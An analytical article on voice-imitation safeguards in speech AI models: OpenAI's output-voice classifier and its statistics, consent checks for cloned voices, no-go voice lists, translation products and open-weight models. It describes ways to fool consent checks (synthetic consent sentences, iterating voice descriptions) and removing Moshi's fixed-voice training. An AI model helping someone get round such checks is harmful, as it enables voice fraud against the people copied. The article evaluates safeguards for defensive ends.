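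Speech in other preset voices was probably the easiest for the classifier to detect. If OpenAI used the four voices ChatGPT had at the time, even thousands of clips would cover only 12 possible switches from one voice to another, and a developer can tune a classifier to tell four known voices apart.

The human recordings presumably covered more voices, but many of them would have sounded nothing like the chosen voice. If the chosen voice is a woman's, a check on pitch alone would catch most of the men. The recordings may also have differed from GPT-4o's output in noise or sound quality. Carbonneau and colleagues found that speaker encoders partly mistake such differences for a change of speaker, so OpenAI's classifier might have rejected some recordings because of their sound quality rather than the voice. It couldn't rely on those differences when GPT-4o itself produced the wrong voice.

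The most relevant clips are those in which GPT-4o used a voice from its prompt, because this is the fault the classifier is meant to stop. OpenAI may have had few natural examples, since it called imitation rare, though it could have provoked more. A clip is harder to classify when the person imitated sounds more like the preset voice. One published encoder made more than twice as many errors when the speakers it compared shared a gender and nationality. OpenAI doesn't say how many of its clips were as hard as one in which GPT-4o imitates a user who sounds like the preset voice.

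It is also unclear whether the test reproduced the conditions in which imitation tends to happen. OpenAI connects imitation with noise in a footnote to the web version of the card, but not in the PDF's passage on unauthorised voices. In the footnote, OpenAI reports that some of the imitations correlated with short, often inaudible messages from the user. These often came from noisy settings, such as driving with the phone in hands-free mode, or from a user who needed to cough. OpenAI adds that turns are cut short or malformed more often in live voice conversations than in text chats.

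This is better evidence for noise as a trigger than the press speculation. It also fits the idea that GPT-4o sometimes continues the user's turn by mistake, because a cough or a clipped message gives the model little to answer. But OpenAI reports a correlation only in "some instances", without counts, and doesn't say how often similar messages didn't lead to voice imitation.

### How much zero misses can prove

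A classifier that misses nothing in a test may still miss some cases in real use. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. For large n, this rate is close to 3 ÷ n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

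| Wrong-voice cases, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the classifier will process later. Fifty clips of one person provide much less information than clips of 50 people. And if only 20 of 300 cases were slips into a similar-sounding user's voice, the 14% limit applies to those slips, because success on the other 280 is little evidence of success on them.

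Rounding could also hide a few misses. If the classifier caught every sample in an easy 90% of the test but missed 4% of the harder 10%, its overall recall would be 99.6%, which rounds to 100%. OpenAI may well have meant exactly 100%, but the published figures can't rule out a weakness in a small, difficult part of the test.

The figures also cover only one product at one point in time. OpenAI wrote that this part of the card focused on ChatGPT, and outside testing of GPT-4o's API, which developers use to run the model in their own software, was still under way.

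### From precision to false alarms

Users are more likely to notice the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean conversations that the classifier cuts off. OpenAI does not publish it, and precision alone is not enough to calculate it. The missing number is the mix of clean and wrong-voice conversations in the test. If P is precision, R is recall, and the test has C clean conversations and W with a wrong voice, the false-alarm rate is

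F = R × (W ÷ C) × (1 − P) ÷ P

For OpenAI's English figures, R is 1 and (1 − P) ÷ P is 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.042. If half the test conversations were clean and half had the wrong voice, the classifier raised false alarms on about 4.2% of the clean ones. If there were ten clean conversations for each wrong-voice one, the false alarm rate was about 0.42%.

Imitation is much rarer in real use than in the test. If it occurred in one of every 10,000 conversations, a classifier with perfect recall and a 4.2% false-alarm rate would correctly block that one and wrongly block about 420 others. Only about 0.24% of its blocks would be correct, compared with its 96% precision in the test.

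| Clean conversations in the test for each wrong-voice one | Implied false-alarm rate | Correct share of blocks in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.042% | 19% |
| 9,999 | 0.0004% | 96% |

Precision carries over to real use only in the last row, where the test has the same mix of conversations as real use. On a test in which 96% of the conversations had a wrong voice, a classifier that blocked everything would have a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0. OpenAI clearly didn't release such a classifier, since ChatGPT's voice mode worked, but the two scores alone don't show that.

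A false-alarm rate of 4.2% would have been very noticeable. Someone who had one voice conversation a day would lose one about every 24 days, compared with about every eight months at 0.42%. If each of ChatGPT's 150 million weekly voice and dictation users had one voice conversation a week, false alarms would cut off more than 6 million conversations a week at 4.2% and more than 600,000 at 0.42%. The user count is from 2026, when GPT-Live was replacing the GPT-4o system, and includes people who only dictate, so these totals are not estimates for 2024.

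OpenAI probably would not have accepted losing one clean conversation in 24, so an evenly split test with ordinary conversations is unlikely to reflect its product. It may have tested many more clean conversations than bad ones, or chosen difficult clean conversations, full of whispers and excited speech. If the clean conversations were difficult, the classifier would cause fewer false alarms in everyday use than in the test. The length of the test conversations also matters, because repeated checks give a long conversation more chances to be flagged. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the real rate without knowing the mix, difficulty and length of the conversations tested.

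The share of correct blocks would also differ between users. If short, noisy messages trigger imitation, people who talk to ChatGPT while driving should encounter it more often. At a false-alarm rate of 0.42%, about 19% of blocks would be correct for a group where imitation occurs in one conversation in 1,000, compared with 2.3% where it occurs in one in 10,000.

### Disconnections in other languages

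OpenAI calls needless disconnections in languages other than English "a product quality and usability issue". The problem looks very small in the published figures, which put precision at 0.95 for those languages and 0.96 for English.

False alarms differ more than precision does. With equal numbers of clean and wrong-voice conversations, a precision of 0.95 implies a false-alarm rate of about 5.3%, compared with 4.2% for English. That is about a quarter more needless disconnections for the same number of clean conversations. Because the precision figures are rounded, the true gap between them could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two percentage points.

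The two tests may also have had different mixes of clean and wrong-voice conversations. If the English test was evenly split but the non-English test had two wrong-voice conversations for every clean one, a precision of 0.95 would mean false alarms on 10.5% of clean non-English conversations, even though the two precision scores differ by only one point.

A single figure for all other languages can also hide a severe problem in one of them. OpenAI notes that the sample covers roughly the 20 most-spoken languages and that "not all languages will perform the same". If 20 languages had equally large, evenly split tests, and 19 of them had the same 4.2% false-alarm rate as English, the remaining one could have a rate of about 26% and the combined precision would still be 0.95. A daily user who spoke that language would lose a conversation about every four days.

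The figures do not include speakers of less common languages. OpenAI's red teamers spoke more than twice as many languages as the sample covers. The system card does not identify the languages in which the classifier did worst.

Some of the extra disconnections may have a cause other than the voice classifier. OpenAI attributes them to its "moderation behavior", and it also checks transcripts of the audio for harmful language. If the system transcribes a language poorly, harmless speech could look like a violation, and the voice classifier's precision would not include that mistake. But OpenAI acknowledges the disconnections immediately before it gives the classifier's scores, so the classifier is probably at least part of the problem.

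The card's separate test of fairness between users would not have found these disconnections, because it used only English speech and measured how well the model answered, not how often the classifier ended the conversation. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's answers to 27 voice samples from speakers in a wide range of countries with its answers to OpenAI's own preset voices, and found similar accuracy and safety behaviour across the voices.

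Users whose language triggers more false alarms have to reconnect and resume their conversations more often, though they did nothing wrong. The recall figures suggest they get the same protection as English speakers. OpenAI chooses the threshold and gets much of the benefit, since an imitation can embarrass the company in public, while a dropped call usually annoys one person. Better reference recordings in those languages might reduce the false alarms without lowering the threshold.

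heise online reported a different problem, that the risk of imitation was higher outside English. OpenAI's figures don't support this. The company published no imitation rates by language, and its admission concerns unnecessary disconnections.

### The case for accepting false alarms

OpenAI's choice is defensible even if most of its blocks are mistakes. A user can restart a dropped conversation, but hearing an assistant speak in the user's voice is alarming and could do lasting damage to trust. On a shared call, the imitation could also mislead other people.

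One way to weigh the two harms is to count the false alarms for each imitation stopped. If one conversation in 10,000 contains an imitation, a false-alarm rate of 4.2% means about 417 needless hang-ups per imitation, a rate of 0.42% means about 42, and a rate of 0.042% means about four. Four needless hang-ups seem acceptable for stopping one imitation. Forty-two is debatable, and 417 would be hard to defend for private chats, where the main harm from imitation is a fright.

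The protection can also be strong without perfect recall. If imitation occurs in one conversation in 10,000 and the classifier misses 1% of cases, an imitation gets past it in one conversation in a million. OpenAI's description of the remaining risk as "minimal" could be fair even if the 100% figure is slightly too high. But the actual risk depends on how often GPT-4o imitates users, which OpenAI has not published, and this calculation leaves out the seconds of wrong voice that a user might hear before a successful block.

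Simon Willison told Ars Technica that, on his reading of the system card, nobody would be able to trick GPT-4o into using an unapproved voice, because OpenAI had "a really robust brute force protection" against it. Tangermann's Futurism article, *ChatGPT Went Rogue, Spoke In People's Voices Without Their Permission*, includes the same quotation. The design partly supports his view, because a clever prompt might cause the model to change its voice, but the classifier checks the resulting audio regardless of the prompt.

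However, Willison was interpreting the card and had not tested the system. His blog entry for the day the card came out, *8th August 2024*, quotes the 100% figure without questioning it. The samples OpenAI lists also don't include audio deliberately altered to pass the classifier. Red teamers tried to defeat the safety measures as OpenAI added them, but the company gives no success rate for attacks on the classifier. Catching every ordinary wrong voice would not prove that it could withstand a skilled attacker, particularly since Baali and colleagues found speaker encoders vulnerable to altered audio.

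### Figures and tests since 2024

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live, published in July 2026, gives no precision, recall or other score for a voice classifier. The red teamers tested the models without the surrounding safeguards, so their favourable result on voice cloning applies only to the models themselves.

OpenAI explains in the GPT-Live card that its new tests for disallowed content are "not prevalence weighted", meaning that they do not reproduce how often each kind of case occurs in real use. A similar warning would have been useful beside GPT-4o's precision. OpenAI built the new tests around requests that the older voice models had not handled ideally. It also says that its monitoring of the GPT-Live models lets it measure prevalence. If that monitoring covers wrong voices, OpenAI could publish how often they occur and how many blocks are correct. Such a report could be as short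 as the counts Kyutai published for Moshi.

July's system card is no longer the latest for these models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1, which may include a newer detection rate. That model has handled voice conversations for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October 2026, and OpenAI opened it to outside developers in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

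The title of an October thread on OpenAI's community forum describes GPT-Live-1.1's "voice identity" changing between reconnections on an Android phone. This is one user's complaint, and nothing indicates that the model copied anyone. The cause could be a fault in how the app restores the chosen voice. The classifier would miss that fault if the app also gave it the wrong voice to check against.

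A brief search in December 2026 found no outside test of OpenAI's voice safeguard. The nearest work concerns other risks or other companies' models. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on GPT-4o's ability to infer sensitive facts about a speaker from audio, and calls for researchers to share their evaluation suites openly. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, researchers measured whether four models, none from OpenAI, kept a consistent voice.

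Outsiders could measure the false alarm rate fairly cheaply. In 5,000 scripted conversations where the model keeps to its authorized voice, a rate of 4.2% would produce about 210 disconnections, 0.42% about 21, and 0.042% about two. Testers could run the same scripts in several languages to compare the rates. They would have to distinguish the classifier's blocks from interruptions caused by network faults or other moderation, and with GPT-Live they would also need to count interrupted replies. Most Advanced Voice users are about to move to GPT-Live, so a new test would mostly measure the newer system.

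Recall is much harder for outside researchers to test, because they would have to wait for the model to make a mistake. If imitation occurs in one conversation in 10,000, collecting 300 cases would take about 3 million conversations. OpenAI can avoid the wait by feeding recordings directly to its classifier, and it could let outside researchers do the same.

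## Voices copied with permission

A custom voice is created for one customer from a recording or a written description. It gives a voice classifier less information than a preset voice does, because it may come with less than a minute of speech from someone OpenAI has never dealt with.

The comparison is nearly the same, but it uses the custom voice as the reference. A customer has to pick the voice when a session begins, so any later switch is a fault. Checking against a list of approved voices would suit custom voices even less than preset ones, because OpenAI lets each organisation keep up to 20 voices made from recordings and 100 made from descriptions.

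OpenAI has not said whether it runs a voice classifier on custom voices. Even a perfect classifier could not detect whether the customer had permission to use the voice. If a fraudster registered a stolen voice, it would become the chosen voice, and the classifier would block any output that didn't sound like the victim. The developer therefore has to check permission when the customer creates the voice.

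### OpenAI's consent recording

As of autumn 2026, only eligible OpenAI customers can copy a voice from a recording, and they must apply through the company's sales team. Approved customers upload two recordings, according to OpenAI's developer guide. In one, the voice actor reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI creating a synthetic version of it. The request fails if the actor departs from the script. The other recording is the sample to be copied, which can last up to 60 seconds. For GPT-Live, it should last at least 10 seconds and contain at least five seconds of speech.

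OpenAI rejects the request if the two recordings come from different speakers. It does not explain how it compares them, but speaker embeddings would be the obvious tool. The comparison is much easier than in a live conversation, because the clips can be longer and nobody is waiting for a reply.

The match stops the simplest kind of voice theft, in which a customer submits a recording of someone else, such as a radio presenter, and reads the consent sentence in their own voice. The request fails because the voices differ. But a match only shows that both recordings sound like the same person. The customer could use another cloning tool to generate the consent sentence in the presenter's voice, then upload it with the genuine recording. A few seconds of the presenter's speech could be enough for this, and OpenAI publishes the exact sentence. The forgery would only need to pass the comparison,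 even if people who know the presenter could tell it was fake.

A genuine consent recording can also be misused. OpenAI ties each uploaded consent to one customer project, so another customer can't refer to it, but that alone would not stop someone who obtained the audio file from uploading it again with a clip of the same actor. The consent sentence doesn't include the customer's name, a date or a purpose. An actor who agreed to voice a hotel's booking line may not have agreed to make political calls, and only a contract can settle which uses the actor agreed to.

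Anyone able to forge the consent recording already has a working copy of the voice, so OpenAI would mainly be giving them a model that can hold a conversation in it. They would also have to get past the sales team, whose screening is probably a better defense against a determined fraudster than the recording is. The recording is more useful against careless customers, such as a company that assumes it may copy an actor's voice because it once paid the actor for an advertisement.

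A strict consent script also excludes some people with good reasons to copy their own voice. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes how doctors used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. A patient in her position might be unable to read the required sentence aloud, or might no longer sound enough like the old recording to match it.

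### Consent that is harder to reuse

Microsoft asks for more detail in the consent statement for its personal voice service. Speakers give their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, and both must match what the customer enters. This makes a recording hard to reuse at another company. It does little to stop someone from faking the statement with synthetic speech, because they can generate the names too, and Microsoft accepts statements recorded beforehand.

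Microsoft sets stricter rules for customers whose own apps let the public create voices. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct requires these apps to generate a new script each time and record the user reading it inside the app. Users may copy only their own voice, cannot submit existing recordings, and must be able to withdraw their voice at any time. The new script prevents users from simply replaying an old interview, which is very unlikely to contain a sentence the app has just written.

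In an older post about its professional voice clones, ElevenLabs, which sells speech generation and voice cloning, described a similar test with a time limit. Users had 10 seconds to read a prompted text aloud, and the company then compared their voice with the uploaded samples. They had five attempts before they needed manual verification, so an impostor also had five chances to pass.

ElevenLabs also does not let customers make a professional clone of someone else's voice, even with that person's consent. According to ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning*, the other person must create and verify the clone in their own account, then share it through a private link. This is stricter than OpenAI's process, where a company can submit recordings of an actor it has hired. People sometimes fail verification of their own voices. ElevenLabs advises them to use the same equipment and a similar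 tone as in their samples, which makes sense because speaker encoders easily mistake a change in recording conditions for a change of speaker.

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) demonstrates a system that uses one recording as both the consent and the voice sample. A language model writes a new consent sentence that names the cloning model, and a second sentence that adds a variety of speech sounds. The user reads both into a microphone, and a speech recogniser checks the words. Because the system copies the voice from this recording, it doesn't need to compare two recordings, and nobody can combine one person's consent with another person's sample.

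Hugging Face concedes that this is not foolproof, because someone could still generate the sentence with another text-to-speech system. Playing that audio into the microphone might be enough to pass the check. A developer could add a detector for synthetic speech or look for a watermark like the one OpenAI now puts in supported GPT-Live audio, but a forger can choose a tool that leaves no watermark.

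### Voices made from a description

OpenAI requires no consent recording for a voice made from a written description, since there is no original speaker to ask. All API customers can use this method, which OpenAI calls prompt-to-voice and supports only in GPT-Live. A customer might ask for a calm adult with an American accent and a mid-range pitch, and specify qualities such as hoarseness or pace. The classifier's reference would have to come from the model's own output, which is the better source even when a recording exists.

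OpenAI's rules forbid children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. The company does not guarantee that a voice is unique and warns that other customers may generate similar ones. If two customers can generate similar voices by chance, a customer can also generate a voice similar to a real person's by chance.

A customer who wanted a particular actor's voice could describe the actor's age, accent and huskiness without giving the name. One attempt would probably fail, because thousands of people fit such a description. But each request produces a new voice, so the customer could use a free speaker encoder to find the one closest to the actor, then refine the description and try again. If each voice had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing for the actor, 100 attempts would have about a 10% chance of producing one that did, even without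 refinement. The limit of 100 saved voices slows this down, unless deleting a voice makes room for another.

Accidental likenesses become likely once enough customers use the service, because the number of possible pairs of voices and celebrities grows so quickly that even a very small chance per pair adds up. To use invented figures, if customers created 100,000 voices, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of being mistaken for any given celebrity's, about ten matches would be expected across 1,000 celebrities.

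OpenAI publishes rules against deliberate imitation but doesn't describe any check that compares a newly created voice with those of real people, though it may have one. The favourable red-teaming result for GPT-Live is little help here, because OpenAI published it in July, two months before it opened the model to developers. The live classifier would not help either, because a voice that resembles someone famous is still the chosen voice, as in the dispute over Sky.

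OpenAI has also become less strict about who can create a voice. In 2024, it did not let Voice Engine's test partners build tools that let individual users create their own voices. Its current guide allows for applications that create voices from written descriptions for their customers, so the person writing the description may have no direct relationship with OpenAI.

### Lists of protected voices

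In its 2024 post about Voice Engine, OpenAI argued that any broad release of synthetic voice technology should include a way to verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to detect and prevent voices too similar to those of prominent figures. The consent recording roughly provides that verification, but OpenAI's guide to custom voices doesn't mention a no-go list.

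ElevenLabs keeps a list of voices it blocks. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in a fake version of President Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs' software. GZERO Media reported that the company banned the account responsible and introduced the list the following month. The list at first covered candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain. In a later update on elections, ElevenLabs said it blocked the voices of hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* now describes the safeguard as covering prominent public figures in general and says the company is working to extend it to other languages.

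ElevenLabs does not publish how many copies the list catches. *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (Huo, May 2024) reported that some popular cloning tools still let users impersonate political leaders, but the report is too old to show how well today's tools work.

At a fixed threshold, a longer list flags more innocent customers, because each new voice is compared with every person on it and any comparison can produce a false match. The table assumes an encoder with an equal error rate of 1% and scores that follow bell curves of equal width. Each row uses the threshold at which the list wrongly flags about 1% of new voices.

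| People on the list | Wrong matches allowed per comparison | Copies of listed people that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 18% |
| 500 | 0.002% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 35% |

A better encoder would catch many more copies. ReDimNet2 reached an equal error rate of 0.29% on a standard English test, and at that rate about 8% of copies would go undetected when checked against a list of 500 people. The developer could also flag more voices and have staff review them, which is practical because voices don't have to be created in real time. If the original encoder flagged 10% of new voices instead of 1%, about 13% of copies would go undetected with the same list.

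Reviewers would still face hard cases, such as a customer who naturally sounds like a senator. That customer has the right to copy their own voice, but the similarity score alone can't distinguish them from an impostor. A new consent recording, made on a video call if necessary, would be better evidence.

Microsoft prohibits customers from simulating the voices of politicians and government officials, even with consent. This means reviewers don't have to judge whether a politician's consent is genuine. But the rule also prevents harmless uses, such as helping a minister keep speaking in their own voice after an illness.

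Neither approach does much to protect people who aren't famous. A fraudster who calls a grandmother pretending to be her grandchild needs to copy that grandchild's voice, and no developer has a list of private individuals' voices. Building one would require collecting voiceprints from millions of people, so the check on consent is their main protection.

### What makes a copy unlawful

Permission matters in law as well as under a developer's rules, though the law varies by country. *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices* (Pappas, 2024) reports that two audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Delaware in August 2024. They alleged that the company had cloned their voices without consent or payment and offered the copies to customers as "Bella" and "Adam". The complaint is only an allegation, but it shows that people can dispute voices in a company's own library as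 well as voices that customers upload. *耳听”可能真的“为虚” AI语音技术滥用该如何应对？* (Wang, 2026) reports on a July 2026 notice in which China's Ministry of State Security summarised the law there. According to the ministry, the Civil Code protects a person's voice by reference to the rules on likeness, and cloning, synthesising or distributing someone's identifiable voice without explicit authorisation infringes their rights. The word "identifiable" could matter for voices made from descriptions, because listeners might recognise a person whose recordings the developer never used.

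### Translation in the speaker's own voice

Some translation products are meant to imitate the user's voice. Google Meet can translate speech during a video call, so one person can speak Spanish and another can hear English. According to 9to5Google's *Google Meet adding real-time speech interpreter, consumer beta today* (2025), the translation preserves the speaker's voice, including tone and emotion. Google made the feature generally available to business customers on selected plans on 27 January 2026 (Google, 2026).

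A classifier built for GPT-4o's preset voices would block every sentence of a translation spoken in the speaker's own voice. A translation system's classifier has to use that speaker's voice as its reference, and in a meeting the reference changes whenever someone else starts talking. If Ana and Ben are both on a call, the translation of Ana's words should sound like Ana. Using Ben's voice instead would be a serious fault, even though both people have agreed to the feature and both voices are allowed on the call.

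The check is also harder than for a preset voice. The system has to build its reference during the call from whatever microphone Ana is using, and at first it has only a few seconds of speech. It then compares Spanish input with English output, and speaker encoders are substantially less accurate across languages. Accent could increase or reduce the difference, depending on the product. Voice Engine kept the speaker's original accent when it translated, so a French speaker's English had a French accent.

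With only a few people on a call, the classifier could pick the participant whose voice is closest to the output instead of requiring a fixed score. This should handle the change of language better, which would tend to lower the scores for everyone speaking Spanish. It would miss a slip into a voice that belongs to nobody on the call, so the system would still need a minimum score.

Other products copy only part of a voice. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes a model, released in June 2026, that handles more than 70 languages and preserves the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. Google does not list timbre among the qualities it preserves. If such a model started from a preset voice and shifted its pitch towards the user's, the output might not closely match either voice. The developer would have to decide how much resemblance to the user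 it intended before setting a threshold.

Permission is less clear when the product translates someone other than its user. A traveller could use a phone to hear a shopkeeper's reply in English, with the shopkeeper's pitch and rhythm. The shopkeeper may have agreed to talk but not to have any part of their voice copied. Having people state their consent before each exchange would make the product impractical, so a developer might reasonably use a preset voice for anyone who hasn't turned on voice copying.

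The greater danger in translation is a mistranslation spoken in the correct voice. If the model drops a "not", Ana's colleagues hear Ana agreeing, in her own voice, to something she refused. A voice classifier would pass that sentence because the voice is correct. Catching the error requires comparing the meaning of the original and translated sentences, for example by transcribing both and having a separate model check the translation.

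## Safeguards at other developers and in open models

Google, Amazon and xAI also sell speech models that hold live conversations. Amazon tests its models for voice drift and imitation, Google warns customers about changing voices in its translation model, and xAI compares recordings before it creates a custom voice. None of the three describes a live voice classifier like GPT-4o's in the model cards and documentation used for this table.

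| Model | How it produces speech | Voices | Check on the output voice | Detection figures | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Directly | 30 preset voices, or a custom voice for each session | Not mentioned | None | Not mentioned |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Directly | Follows the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch | Not mentioned | None | Not mentioned |
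| Amazon Nova Sonic | Directly | Preset voices | Tests for drift and imitation, but no live check mentioned | None | On all speech |
| xAI Grok Voice 3.0 | Apparently through text-to-speech | 28 preset voices, or a custom voice | Only when a customer creates a custom voice | None | Not mentioned |

A company may not mention all its safeguards, partly because describing them could help people evade them. In the cards for its two speech models, Google refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the general-purpose model on which it based both, for risks and mitigations.

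### Google's warning about changing voices

Google acknowledges that its translation model can use the wrong voice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), a model card from August, lists two possible problems: the voice may shift after long pauses, and the model may "get stuck on one voice" when several people speak in quick succession. Another version of the card, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, also includes the possibility that a voice may change gender. Neither version reports how often these errors occur or mentions the model imitating unauthorized voices.

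If the model gets stuck on one voice in a meeting, it could speak Ben's translated words in the voice it was using for Ana. Listeners who identify speakers by voice might then attribute Ben's opinion to Ana. It is unclear how much that voice would sound like Ana, because Google doesn't list timbre among the qualities the model preserves.

A check for voice drift would not catch this, because the output voice stays steady. The system would have to detect from the incoming audio that a different person had started talking. A shift after a pause is easier to detect, since the system can compare the new speech with the same person's earlier translations. A change of gender is easier still, and a simple pitch check would catch many cases.

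Google has published less about the voice of its conversational model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reports results on three benchmarks, which cover long conversations, reasoning about recordings, and calling software functions, but none of them measures whether a model keeps to its own voice. The safety policies Google lists cover six kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and harassment, and a polite answer in the user's voice would probably not violate any of them.

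Developers using Google's models can choose from 30 preset voices or replicate a custom voice for each session, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*. The example code in Google's *Live API capabilities guide* uses a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Live, so the March card may not describe Google's current safeguards.

### Amazon's tests for drift and imitation

Of these three companies, Amazon describes the most relevant testing. Its 2025 technical report on Nova Sonic lists "voice drift and imitation" among the risks its red teamers looked for. Amazon also tested whether the model's voices matched their predefined profiles. The safety tests included single-turn and multi-turn conversations, several languages and different speaking styles, but Amazon does not report how often the model departed from its predefined voices.

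Amazon also moderates Nova Sonic's input and output during conversations. It describes this moderation as a way to detect unsafe or malicious prompts, so there is no reason to assume that the moderation also detects when the model speaks in the wrong voice.

In its December 2025 report on the Nova 2 models, Amazon says it adapted its automated red teaming to the new speech features, but again gives no results for voice drift or imitation. The first figure came in May 2026, when Amazon's cloud business, AWS, updated Nova 2 Sonic. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2*, the update reduced "speaker drift" by 52% on an internal customer service dataset.

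The figure confirms that the earlier version drifted often enough for Amazon to measure the problem and want to fix it. But without a starting rate, customers can't work out how often the voice still changes. If the rate fell from 5% of conversations to 2.4%, a busy call centre would still encounter the fault every day, but it would be rare if the rate fell from 0.05% to 0.024%. AWS also doesn't define speaker drift. It describes the benefit as "more consistent voice quality", so drift could include changes in sound quality that no listener would mistake for a different person.

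AWS's *Amazon Nova Foundation Models* now lists a newer model, Nova 2.5 Sonic, with a context of up to a million tokens. A long context might help the model keep the same voice, but it isn't always enough. Raon-SpeechChat's voice changed sharply in the last two to three minutes of ten-minute conversations, even though the model kept the whole conversation in its context.

### Whether Grok's speech stage hears the user

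xAI, which calls itself SpaceXSI in its current documentation, may have a design that makes it hard for its model to imitate users. In xAI's *Speech to Speech*, a developer guide last updated in October 2026, the company explains how customers can correct the pronunciation of a brand name. The system finds the name in the model's output and replaces it with a phonetic spelling "before text-to-speech", while the transcript keeps the original spelling. So Grok Voice 3.0 seems to write its reply as text before a later stage speaks it. If that stage receives only the text and the chosen voice, it has no recording of the user to imitate.

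LiveKit, a company that helped launch xAI's voice service for developers, had earlier described Grok differently, writing that it processes speech input and output "within a single model". xAI may have changed the design since then, or both descriptions could be true if the model contains one stage that generates text and another that generates speech. Alibaba's Qwen models have this structure, and their speech stage receives more than the text. If Grok's does too, some of the user's timbre could still reach it.

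xAI does check voices when customers create custom ones. According to SpaceXSI's *Custom Voices*, the customer reads a verification phrase, and the company compares speaker embeddings from that clip and the main recording. It also states that customers can't clone a voice from an existing recording. However, the example code in SpaceXSI's *Voice Overview* creates a custom voice by uploading an audio file and includes no verification phrase. The company may verify such customers in another way, but the example doesn't show how.

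This check happens before the first conversation, so it cannot detect a later change of voice. But it requires a speaker encoder and a recording of each custom voice, so the company already has the main things it would need for a live check. The remaining work would mostly be engineering and deciding how many false alarms to accept.

### Checks that customers can add

A business that buys one of these models can add its own voice classifier without waiting for the developer, because the classifier needs only the generated audio and a reference for the chosen voice, and the business has both. A bank that uses Grok Voice on its phone line, for example, could score the audio on its own server before passing it to the caller. SpaceXSI charges $0.08 a minute, or $4.80 an hour, for Grok Voice. At the earlier estimate of about 0.7 cents per hour of speech for a large speaker encoder, the check would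 add roughly 0.14% to the bill.

The customer would have to maintain the check as the model changes. AWS installed its May update to Nova 2 Sonic automatically over eight days. A customer with its own classifier might have seen the scores change during that time for no obvious reason, and would have needed new reference clips. xAI lets customers stay on a named version of its model, which makes the check easier to maintain until xAI retires that version.

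The customer also has to decide what happens when a reply fails the check. The system could hang up, or in some cases it could switch to a text-to-speech program that finishes the reply in the same voice. xAI offers the same set of voices for conversation and text-to-speech, and already lets customers insert a scripted line that bypasses the conversational model. Amazon has added voices to Nova 2 Sonic that match those in Polly, its text-to-speech service. With this fallback, the caller would hear a short pause and a slightly flatter delivery after a false alarm, but the conversation would continue. Neither company describes using its voices this way.

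Outside researchers could use the same access to measure voice drift. Kim and colleagues simulated 90 ten-minute conversations for each model. Repeating them would take at most 900 minutes, which would cost $72 in fees with Grok Voice or $45 with GPT-Live-1. Simulating the user would cost extra. Ninety conversations are enough to detect common drift but not rare imitation, because even if none of them contained an imitation, the true rate could still be about 3%.

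### What open weights change

The developer of a closed model can run a classifier on every conversation, but the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce this, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and run the model on their own computer. The developer can supply a voice classifier with the model, and many users would probably leave it on, since they don't want their assistant to imitate them. But the classifier is a separate program, so someone who wants the model to use a forbidden voice can run the model without it.

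A restriction that comes from training is harder to avoid. Kyutai trained Moshi to speak in a fixed voice before releasing the model openly in September 2024, so everyone who downloads the weights gets this restriction.

NVIDIA removed it cheaply when it turned Moshi into PersonaPlex. The training took 48 processor-hours, which would cost $144 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for renting a GPU. The 2,250 hours of synthetic dialogue would cost about $1,800 at SpaceXSI's text-to-speech price of $15 per million characters, assuming an ordinary speaking rate of about 54,000 characters an hour. A quarter of that dialogue, which worked nearly as well, would cost about $460. The larger expense was probably the researchers' time designing the method, which people who copy the published method don't have to pay for.

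PersonaPlex can imitate whatever voice sample the user supplies at the start of a conversation without further training, so a company can use it to give each of its products a different voice. But the model receives only sound, so it can't determine whether the person in the sample agreed to be copied. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni also accepts a voice sample in its prompt. As with custom voices, a classifier that used the sample as its reference would approve a stolen voice.

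### Withholding the voice encoder

Some speech models take their voice from an embedding, which an encoder computes from a recording. A developer can also publish such a model with a set of ready-made embeddings but withhold the encoder. Users can then choose from the supplied voices, but they can't easily produce an embedding of another person's voice.

Withholding the speaker encoder doesn't work if the developer used a public one, because users can download it themselves. A skilled user with the model's weights could also adjust one of the supplied embeddings until the output sounded like the neighbour. That takes more work than uploading a clip, so withholding the encoder would mainly stop casual misuse.

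PersonaPlex could not be protected this way because it uses the same codec to process the voice sample and the user's speech. Without that component, it could not process what the user says.

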